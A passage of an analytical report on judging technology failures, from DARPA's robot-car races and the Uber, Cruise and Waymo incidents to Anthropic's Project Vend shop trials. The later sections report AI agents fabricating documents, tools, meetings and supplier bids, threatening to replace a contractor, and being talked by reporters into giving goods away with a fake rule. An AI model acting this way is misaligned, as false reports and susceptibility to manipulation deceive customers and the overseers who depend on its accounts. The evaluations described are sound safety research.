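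DARPA responded to this gap with a harder test. In the Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007, the vehicles had to obey traffic rules, merge, park and handle junctions at up to 30 miles per hour. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course, and Boss, a Chevrolet from a team led by Carnegie Mellon, won. The same calculation gives one failure every 99 miles, hardly better than in the desert, though the conditions were much harder. McBride and colleagues note that some of the finishers had needed human help, so even this figure overstates the vehicles' reliability.

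The traffic was also gentler than on a real street. Bojarski, Chen, Jackel and colleagues recall in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) that professional drivers in a fleet of Ford saloons drove conservatively, and that DARPA supplied closely spaced waypoints along the route. The robots had more trouble with one another. MIT's car came up behind Cornell University's, which had stopped in the road, and treated it as a stationary object. As MIT's car pulled back in after overtaking, Cornell's moved off and hit it. *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (MIT Technology Review, 2007) reports that neither car was seriously damaged, and that MIT's also came close to a head-on crash with a German entry. The two cars that collided had misjudged each other, a problem that a test with a single robot could not have exposed.

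Berger and Rumpe (2008) wrote in *Autonomes Fahren* that DARPA had achieved its declared aim of proving that autonomous driving was possible in principle. The contest supports that claim well, but it is much weaker evidence for how soon or how safely a driverless car could share a street with cyclists and impatient commuters.

### How the failure became a founding story

The 2004 race helped DARPA more after 2005 than it had at the time, because it gave the agency a baseline for the second race. DARPA told Congress that the main news story was the improvement in just 19 months, from vehicles that could complete 5% of a route to vehicles that finished one.

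The favourable view of the 2004 race came only partly from hindsight. *Scientific American* called it "a resounding success" in December 2004, before the 2005 race, because so many people had attempted something so difficult. If every vehicle had failed again in 2005, few people would have remembered that verdict. The 2004 race, with its burning tyres, would have looked like the first of two expensive embarrassments after a decade of disappointing research, and Tether's remark that finishing didn't matter would have sounded like an excuse. Yet the list of faults from 2004 would have been the same. Later events can show whether those faults could be fixed, but they don't change how well Sandstorm performed in its 7.4 miles.

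The ethnographer Göde Both, who did fieldwork with driverless-car researchers, writes in CASTAC's *What Drives Research in Self-driving Cars?* that people in the field usually recount the three contests as a "narrative of progress", from no finishers to a handful and then to city driving. They take this sequence as proof that mastering everyday traffic is only a matter of time. Thrun has called the 2005 race "the birth moment of the modern self-driving car", and Stanley is in the National Museum of American History. Carnegie Mellon's team leader, William "Red" Whittaker, told Electronic Design in 2007 that people's sense of what is possible "never goes back" once it changes.

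Stayton describes a European programme that ended in the mid-1990s with about 1,000 kilometres of largely automated driving in normal traffic on motorways around Paris, followed by a drive from Munich to Copenhagen. These drives were closer to everyday driving than anything in the Mojave. Yet in Smithsonian Magazine's *How a Blue SUV Named Stanley Revolutionized Driverless Car Technology*, Thrun said that efforts before 2005 "had led nowhere". He may have meant that they had not led to a product, which was true, but leaving them out also simplifies the story of how the field began.

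The contests did contribute to progress in the field. According to Both, DARPA drew influential researchers into what had been a marginal field. The development of one laser scanner is a fairly clear technical example. Team DAD, which had two members in 2004, brought a rotating scanner with 64 sensors to the 2005 race. The company Velodyne sold a version of it, which was Boss's main sensor in 2007. It is harder to say how much of the overall progress came from the contests, since DARPA was also paying for a conventional four-year research programme on robots that learned to navigate. Both also cites the transport engineer Steven Shladover, who doubted that technology for military needs would transfer well to civilian roads.

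People remember DARPA's later Robotics Challenge differently from the Grand Challenge. It asked for robots that could work in disaster zones, and DARPA (2014) explained that strong results in the 2013 trials had encouraged it to make the finals harder. At the finals in June 2015, robots fell over while opening doors and climbing out of vehicles, and videos of the falls spread online. Three teams completed all eight tasks, but the falls were more entertaining to watch. DARPA did not repeat the event, so no later contest could show improvement, as one had after the first Grand Challenge.

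### Changes of mind without measurements

DARPA officially aimed to change beliefs, writing that a successful demonstration "could shift perceptions" among technical specialists and military users. It later told Congress that this had happened, but the evidence it gave was mostly about how much exposure the challenge had received.

Congress set its goal for unmanned vehicles before the first race, so the contest cannot have caused it. The defence act for 2006 required DARPA to report more about prizes, including their costs and any plans to put the technology into service. Legislators were evidently interested in the money, but the requirement does not show what they thought of driverless vehicles.

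After the 2004 failure, a senior defence official judged that the contest showed promise and approved the larger prize. DARPA displayed the five finishers in the Pentagon's courtyard in December 2005 and credited such events with promoting acceptance of unmanned vehicles, but offered no survey of officers to support this. TerraMax's manufacturer transferred some of the technology to an army supply truck, which it demonstrated in January 2006. But in 2014, a year before Congress's deadline, DARPA was still citing development work for the Marine Corps as evidence of progress, and admitted that the contests' effects were not easy to quantify.

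DARPA listed the newspapers and broadcasters that had covered the 2005 race and said the coverage had increased public awareness. It does not seem to have surveyed the public. The only survey in its report went to the teams, who called the qualifying event "inspiring".

The best available indicator of a change in belief among engineers is the number of teams that applied. Applications rose from 106 to 195 after a failure that the press had mocked, and 160 of the teams were new. Some of the new teams may have decided that the task was possible after all, but DARPA had also doubled the prize, and far more people had heard of the race.

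## Driverless cars on public streets

The desert races took place on a closed course, but companies that later tested driverless cars on public streets needed ordinary traffic to find out how the cars would cope with it. Most of the participants in these tests therefore never volunteered. The company and any employee in the driver's seat accept the risk, but a pedestrian crossing the road cannot refuse it and usually does not know that a test is under way.

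Defenders of street testing can answer that human drivers already endanger the same woman without her consent. Crashes killed 36,560 people on American roads in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) told the US Senate, and human error contributed to the large majority of crashes. If driverless cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, delaying them also causes deaths. This argument is serious, but it depends on somebody learning from the tests and on the lessons reaching people outside the company.

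In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, the science-policy researcher Jack Stilgoe distinguishes between what the cars learn and what society learns about them. A company's software can improve with every mile while regulators and the public find out very little. His main example is the death of Joshua Brown, who was killed in 2016 when the Tesla he had set to steer itself drove into a truck. Stilgoe's essay *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes an NTSB employee who said the data proved the car had failed to detect the truck, "but it was not sufficient to let us know why." Stilgoe also thought it was a mistake to dismiss the crash because Brown's car was not fully self-driving, since publicity about self-driving cars had encouraged drivers to treat their own cars as if they were.

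In *Co-existence or displacement*, the sociologist Noortje Marres (2020) studied street trials in London, Milton Keynes and Coventry. The promoters said that testing on open roads would help cars fit into their social surroundings. Marres found that the trials treated those surroundings mainly as a car's interactions with nearby road users. They left out wider changes in relations between people, which might include who is expected to give way and who is responsible for an injury. In *Do automated vehicle trials test society?*, Marres (2025) answered "a firm no and yes". The trials do test social arrangements, but they are designed with little attention to the social side. The two best-known American crashes support her view, because investigators learned at least as much about companies and regulators as about cars.

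### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings twenty months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

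The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop or steer around her. The software first classified her as a vehicle and then reclassified her several times, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was heading, so it never determined that she was walking into the car's path. It did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. By then the situation was beyond what Uber had designed the system's braking to handle. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, KQED reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings.

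The employee could still have braked, but a camera inside the car showed her looking down for an extended period towards where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors it listed included Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

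A single death is weak evidence of how often Uber's cars would have killed people. Assuming they had driven roughly three million miles by then, one death is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from one per half a million miles to one per 120 million miles. That range includes the human rate of one death per 69 million miles that McBride and colleagues used in their comparison.

The investigators found from the logs that Uber's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross away from a marked crossing. Every car running the same software had this fault, and people jaywalk every day. A single failure can justify grounding a whole fleet if investigators can trace it to a cause that will recur, even though one case gives no usable failure rate.

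Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That was useful evidence that the engineers had fixed this fault. But they knew which crash the new software had to avoid, so the result is weak evidence about how it would respond to a pedestrian in some other unusual position.

When California stopped Uber from testing without a permit in late 2016, Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona invited the company to bring its cars to his state, which had very few rules for them. Eight days after Herzberg's death, Ducey suspended Uber's permission to test. He left the state's other testers alone, and Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, opened a taxi service near Phoenix that December. Ducey thus treated the death as a problem with one company, although Slovic's idea of signal value might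 have suggested a reaction against the whole technology. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber but charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The NTSB thought the problem went beyond Uber. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review the plan before any testing. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require safety assessments from testers, a request described in the agency's reply (NHTSA, 2020).

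### What Cruise showed the regulators

By the autumn of 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running taxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car. According to Fortune (2024), the Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side collision and began to pull over. The car dragged the woman, who was pinned between its wheels, about 20 feet and injured her severely.

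The Nissan's driver caused the first collision, and a careful human driving the Cruise car might not have avoided the second. The dragging was a separate and more troubling failure, because a human driver who had just hit a pedestrian would be expected to check where the pedestrian was before moving again. The dragging was also easy to leave out of an account of the crash, because a video that ended when the car first stopped would show a driverless car braking for a woman another driver had knocked down.

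Cruise's staff met federal, state and city officials the next day. Cruise later published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 200,000 documents. The review found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but the internet connection was poor and some officials could not see the whole video. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the review's central criticism, that Cruise "did not verbally point out these facts" in its meetings.

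The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said that the footage it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Both accounts may be honest, because the video could have played properly on Cruise's side of the call and frozen on the DMV's. Cruise would have prevented the dispute if it had also mentioned the dragging aloud.

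Cruise gave journalists a worse account than it gave officials. According to IoT World Today, the review described Cruise's leaders as "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car had caused the accident. They told reporters about the Nissan and the stop. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* adds that the company did not correct its press statement or release the full video once it knew about the dragging. According to InsideEVs, a second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, accused Cruise of withholding the dragging from its first report and of giving the commission no video.

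On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for cars without a human driver, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The review blamed the suspension on a "self-inflicted wound" by senior staff, which would mean that Cruise could have kept its permits by being candid. That is plausible, since Arizona and California had both tolerated many lesser incidents, but the DMV might have suspended the permits over the dragging alone.

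The review found no proof that anybody at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Cruise and GM were both clients of the law firm, and that the review quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The finding also calls for caution because Cruise admitted in November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report that left out the dragging to influence a federal investigation.

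The dispute harmed Cruise far more than most crashes harm a carmaker. Cruise's chief executive resigned within weeks, and the company laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff (SiliconANGLE, 2024). GM stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024.

Regulators cannot ride in every car, so they depend on the operator's video and logs, much as Boyle's readers depended on his reports of experiments. An operator that leaves out the worst part of one crash gives regulators reason to doubt its account of every other trip. That doubt can matter more than the crash itself when a regulator decides whether to renew a permit. Two companies with similar cars and crash rates might therefore deserve different treatment if one of them withheld information about a crash.

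### Fear before and after the crashes

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has regularly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The dates below are publication dates.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | 78% |
| January 2018 | 63% |
| May 2018 | 73% |
| March 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | About 60% |

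The January 2018 survey came out less than two months before Herzberg died, so the ten-point rise in fear by May looks like the effect of her death. The rise is too large to be a fluke of sampling, since two random samples of a thousand people each would seldom differ by more than about four points by chance. AAA blamed well-publicised accidents for the increase, according to Cars.com's *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*.

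But the two surveys cannot separate the effect of Herzberg's death from that of other events that spring. *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* (Hawkins) mentions several prominent crashes, two of them fatal. A Tesla driver died in California five days after Herzberg, and many people would not have distinguished a driver-assistance system from a driverless test car. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) gives 78% for the previous survey, in early 2017, which is higher than the figure after the crash. Fear had therefore dropped by 15 points in less than a year, to 63% in January, without any obvious event to explain it. If January's figure was unusually low, some of the later rise may have been a return to normal.

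Later figures make it even harder to attribute changes in the survey results to crashes. Fear rose by 13 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, more than it had after Herzberg's death, even though the Cruise crash had not yet happened. It was slightly lower in the first survey after that crash. Applying the same simple comparison here would lead to the wrong conclusion that the Cruise crash reassured people.

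AAA also asks about riding in a self-driving car, whereas both victims were on foot. After Tempe, somebody could reasonably decide that the cars were safe to ride in but dangerous to walk in front of, and the question would not detect that change. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with fully automated taxis and private cars declined over the period, while comfort with automated trains increased. AAA's annual survey, by contrast, shows less fear of riding at the end of those years than at the start. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share who said they would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13% in the 2025 survey.

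To isolate the effect of a crash, a researcher needs a comparison group. If a survey was under way when the crash occurred, the researcher can compare people who answered just before the news with similar people who answered just after. The researcher can also choose at random who reads about a crash, as laboratory studies of reactions to AI errors do, though people may react differently to a story in a laboratory than to weeks of television coverage. AAA's yearly figures offer neither comparison. They show that the public was more afraid after March 2018 and make it likely that the crashes contributed, but they do not measure how much one death changed people's minds.

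### Waymo's crash rate and the freeway ban

Waymo has the best crash record of any driverless-car company for which there is a large count. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
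|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 1,020. These include crashes that were other people's fault. The advantage varied a good deal with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes.

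A company's claims about its own safety deserve suspicion, but this comparison is easier to check than most. NHTSA has required operators to report crashes since 2021, and Waymo publishes the identifying number of each report it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for those not reported to police, using a national estimate that may not fit these cities. It doesn't make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably understates its advantage in those categories. A smaller study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68% lower,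 according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so data from earlier miles may describe a system that no longer exists. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison. Both points are correct. Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles are too few to compare deaths separately. At one death per 69 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about four deaths over that distance.

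The comparison's most important limit for what happened next is that it covers surface streets but not freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled its cars to correct the software, and its recall report described more than a dozen such incursions. Waymo began restoring the rides in late July.

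On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. A video of the second incident spread widely online. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reported that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated incursions into active work zones. Waymo also suspended its freeway rides in other states. They had not resumed by the end of the month, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

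Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that the Route 101 incident had caused no injury or collision. Such an incident does not affect the 82% figure, because a car that drives past a road crew without hitting anyone adds miles to Waymo's record but no crashes. The DMV could still reasonably worry about it, because workers on foot in a closed lane rely on traffic to stay out, and a single mistake at freeway speed could kill several people.

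The DMV also had stronger evidence than one alarming video. Waymo had found the fault in May, made changes and returned to the freeways, where its cars repeated the same mistake that summer. The failed repair was enough to show, even without a precise failure rate, that the company did not yet have the problem under control.

A Waymo passenger can therefore believe the crash figures and still agree with the ban. The figures are good evidence that the cars have prevented injuries on city streets, on average and over several years. The ban concerns a particular fault on freeways and lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV left the city service running, which fits the evidence well. If it had banned that too and people had driven the same distances themselves, there would have been about three more injury crashes per million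 miles, based on Waymo's rates. Waymo's published comparison gives no freeway crash rate, so it cannot be used to make the same estimate for freeways. If the cars were otherwise much safer than people at freeway speeds, the ban may turn out to have caused more injuries than it prevented. Waymo is in the best position to show this, by publishing its freeway miles and every incursion, including those in which nobody was hurt.

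## Anthropic's office shop and the Wall Street Journal newsroom

Project Vend is the best-known trial of an AI agent in business, but it has no public count of failures comparable to Waymo's crash figures. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and late that year it lent a similar AI-run vending machine to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. Mainly snacks and metal cubes were at stake, much less than on a freeway. The project grew out of a computer simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety.

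### The simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has AI models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks up wholesalers on the web, orders stock by email and sets prices. A second AI agent stands in for the person who fills the machine, and another model writes the wholesalers' replies. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent goes ten days without paying the fee, and the score is the agent's net worth at that point.

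Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its net worth rose in only three runs. In the shortest run, it tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived, treated the resulting error as a catastrophe and announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. Other models' failures usually began with the same mistake about delivery times, which a person could have corrected by checking again later.

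The email to the FBI became the benchmark's most famous result. It occurred in one of five runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends from under 1% to about 72%. But Backlund and Petersson also published each model's average and worst results, which show that every model was erratic, even if the FBI email was a rare event.

The simulation represented customers with a formula that calculated daily sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. These customers could not ask for discounts, so the simulation could not test whether the agent would grant them too readily, which became its main weakness in the real shop.

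Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which ran the trial. In the podcast interview Latent Space's *Reality*, they say that Anthropic, whose model the trial tested, was already a customer for their safety tests when they proposed a real shop. They also say that they choose projects partly by asking what would be fun, and that they wanted the machine in an office because they expected people to vandalise it in a public place.

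### A month in the lunchroom

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, posted on 27 June 2025, covers about a month of trading. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 model nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Claudius kept notes on things like its cash balance and reread them later.

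The agent's email tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its staff restocked the shelves. The shop was partly a field trial and partly staged, because the customers were real and unscripted but the organisers had arranged the supply side.

The customers were Anthropic employees who, according to the company, immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. Lewis-Kraus reports in the *New Yorker* article *What Is Claude?* that they requested methamphetamine and medieval weapons, which Claudius refused to supply. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of obscure products, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, but much worse at making money.

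| What Claudius did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| Did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online | Competence |
| Told customers to pay into an account that it had invented | Probably competence |
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss | Competence |
| Charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where it was free | Competence |
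| Handed out discount codes, and some free goods, to people who pressed for them | Unclear |
| Threatened to replace Andon Labs after an employee corrected it | Conduct |
| Claimed to be a person | Probably competence |

Demand for the metal cubes began when an employee jokingly requested one made of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted their own. Lewis-Kraus reports that selling the cubes cheaply cut the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April.

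The discounts are harder to classify, since nobody lied or stole but the agent still put its customers' wishes ahead of its instructions. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off until one of them asked whether this was wise, since they made up "99%" of its customers. It agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It could state the right policy, so it did not simply misunderstand the business. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too ready to agree with whoever was asking.

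On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it wrote that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had altered it as an April Fool's joke. After that it stopped claiming to be a person.

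These statements were false, but there is some evidence that they were not deliberate lies. Claudius recorded the imaginary meeting in its own notes as well as telling employees about it, and it had no obvious reason to falsify those notes. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode, but acknowledges that Claudius had discovered that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For example, it had been told that it was using email when it was really using Slack. This deception may have contributed to the confusion.

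Anthropic's post does not include the number of conversations or how often staff stepped in, so most of these stories show only that such failures can happen. The shop did not make a profit, and the evidence for this is better because Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value over the whole period.

### A chief executive called Seymour Cash

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* post, published on 18 December 2025, describes how the company and Andon Labs tried to repair the business. They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item, a web browser and a way to collect payment in advance. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. A second agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts and other merchandise. The organisers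 also opened a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and set sales targets. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic reports these changes as proportions rather than sums of money, so readers cannot tell whether the refunds cancelled out the savings on discounts. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable in spite of Cash.

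Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the second phase went on. This result combines all the locations, so profits from one machine could mask losses from another, but it is still a better summary than a selection of anecdotes.

It is much harder to say why the business improved. Anthropic admits there was no clean break between the phases, because it kept changing the system throughout. The customers changed too, since employees had begun to tire of haggling. If they asked for fewer discounts, the number granted would have fallen even under the old model with no manager. Five changes, each either present or absent, allow 32 versions of the shop. Anthropic observed only a few, each at a different time and with more experienced customers than the last.

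Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most effective changes. This is plausible, because an agent that looks up an item's cost before quoting a price is less likely to sell it at a loss. But to measure the effect, the company would have had to run similar shops at the same time, some with the checks and some without.

Simulations make this kind of comparison easier. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the revised benchmark covers a full simulated year, averages five runs per model and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Andon gives every model the same simple scaffolding, so differences between models do not come from better tools. Newer models do not always do better. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a May 2026 post by Andon, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than the earlier Opus 4.7 and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers.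 Even in a simulation, final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, as *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on another vending benchmark, notes.

Back in the office, the improved agents remained easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds before another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one option. Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive, and the organisers had to restore Cash.

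### Reporters as customers

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had grown used to the shop and were trying fewer tricks on it. The company wanted new red-teamers, so it gave both the first and second versions of the system to the *Journal*'s newsroom, which it described as an adversarial environment outside its control. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) names Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, as the experiment's leader.

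The *Journal*'s own account, in a passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes, describes how Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it had broken a company rule about disclosing somebody's identity in the chat. The rule was fake. Barry demanded that the agent "stop charging for goods", and it cut every price to zero.

Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. An AI chief executive did not prevent the failure, which is consistent with what Anthropic had seen in its own office, where Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents ran on the same model.

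Anthropic's employees had already shown that a customer could talk the agent into giving things away. In the newsroom trial, people outside the AI industry did it too, despite the repairs made in the second phase. The trial does not show how often ordinary customers would try this or succeed.

Another reason to doubt that the result applies to most shops is that supermarket customers usually cannot message whoever sets the prices. If a shop kept its agent away from customers, they could not use Barry's trick on it. The agent would still have to read messages from suppliers, though, and some might be fraudulent.

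### Seven machines and 500 users

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, while press accounts mostly describe one machine at a time. The machines used six different models and had more than 500 users. Total sales were over $14,000, or roughly $28 per user. No agent had made a meaningful profit, although Andon's staff regularly intervened.

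Some of the failures were far larger on paper than anything in the newsroom. One agent started a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40 of revenue. After somebody questioned the finances, it asked Andon for guidance and cancelled the orders. In another case, people copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to approve every purchase.

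That approval step limited the losses because people stopped the agents' most expensive bad decisions. The sales figures are therefore for a business that people and agents ran together. A company that removed the human check would face larger losses than those recorded in the trials.

The report is more worrying about the agents' honesty than most of the press coverage. Andon says deception can be hard to tell from forgetfulness, and agents usually corrected false statements when challenged. One exception was an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, which claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart. When one of Andon's founders asked about the tool, the agent supplied technical details, and it did not admit it had made the tool up even after he threatened to shut it down.

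In another case, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, was asked for a safety inspection document that did not exist. In its written reasoning, which survives, the agent noted that it had no such file and considered saying that it was still looking. It then sent an invented summary and link. This was a conduct failure, since the agent had already noted that it did not have the document.

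Andon also looked for power-seeking, meaning an agent's attempts to gain more resources or control than its task requires. The agents tried to find new customers and markets, as any shop might, but Andon saw none of them refuse a shutdown or collect sensitive customer information. In the deployment where one agent acted as chief executive, the others worked under it for months without trying to overrule it. The agents' language could be alarming, as when the chief executive filled its reasoning with talk of a "nuclear" crisis and an "empire" during a delay over refunds, but it did not act on that talk.

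This is reassuring evidence about those models in those jobs. Even if each machine counted as an independent trial, seven machines without power-seeking would be compatible with power-seeking in up to 35% of such deployments. Andon's monitoring was also imperfect. Its staff read almost every exchange with customers, but they relied partly on other AI models to search the much larger volume of reasoning and messages between agents. Those monitors received only a few messages at a time and often could not determine whether a statement was true.

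Users at most of these companies tried to fool the agents, often several times a day at every machine. Andon welcomed this as free safety testing but acknowledged that it might "sacrifice some realism". The constant tricks probably made the agents look worse at business than they would have with ordinary customers, and they also gave Andon little chance to see what an agent does during a quiet month.

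### Middle managers or a disaster

Anthropic concluded in its post on the first phase that "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon". It argued that better tools and models could fix many of the failures, and that an AI manager would only need to be competitive with a person at a lower cost. Al-Sibai, in *Anthropic Let an AI Agent Run a Small Shop*, read the same post as showing "just how bad AI is at managing things in the real world". Futurism was still calling the shop a disaster months later.

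Al-Sibai was right about the result. Anthropic wrote in its post that it would not hire Claudius and that a failure would suggest agents were not yet ready to manage businesses. But as with the first Grand Challenge, the forecast depended on whether the faults could be fixed. The second phase gives the forecast some support, since better tools and models coincided with better results. The press accounts concentrated on the funniest faults, so they did little to help readers judge whether the faults were fixable.

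Anthropic's forecast, "plausibly on the horizon", is also vague because it gives no date or standard of success. The company reported in December that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, including help to get out of bad deals. Neither Anthropic nor Andon says what that support would have cost at normal wages, and an AI manager that needs a person on call may not be cheaper than a human one. In June 2026 Petersson went further and told Fortune (2026) that AI was "zero years away" from running a vending machine business, though he admitted in the same interview that his company's AI became overwhelmed when people asked for a hundred things at once.

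In the simulation, later models have largely stopped collapsing, and some win by behaving badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in August 2026 Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 in a competition between agents. It invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 4.8, which performed poorly in May, had shown none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that Andon had seen in other recent Claude models. Two models are too few to establish that honesty reduces profits, and the simulation harmed no real customers. Still, anyone who concluded in 2025 that agents were too inept to be dangerous in business now has less reason to think so.

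Coverage changed when Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the vending test in February 2026. Radio Royal recalled the office shop as a "hilarious failure" and suggested that people might worry about how the new model had succeeded.

### Whether the failure was an advertisement

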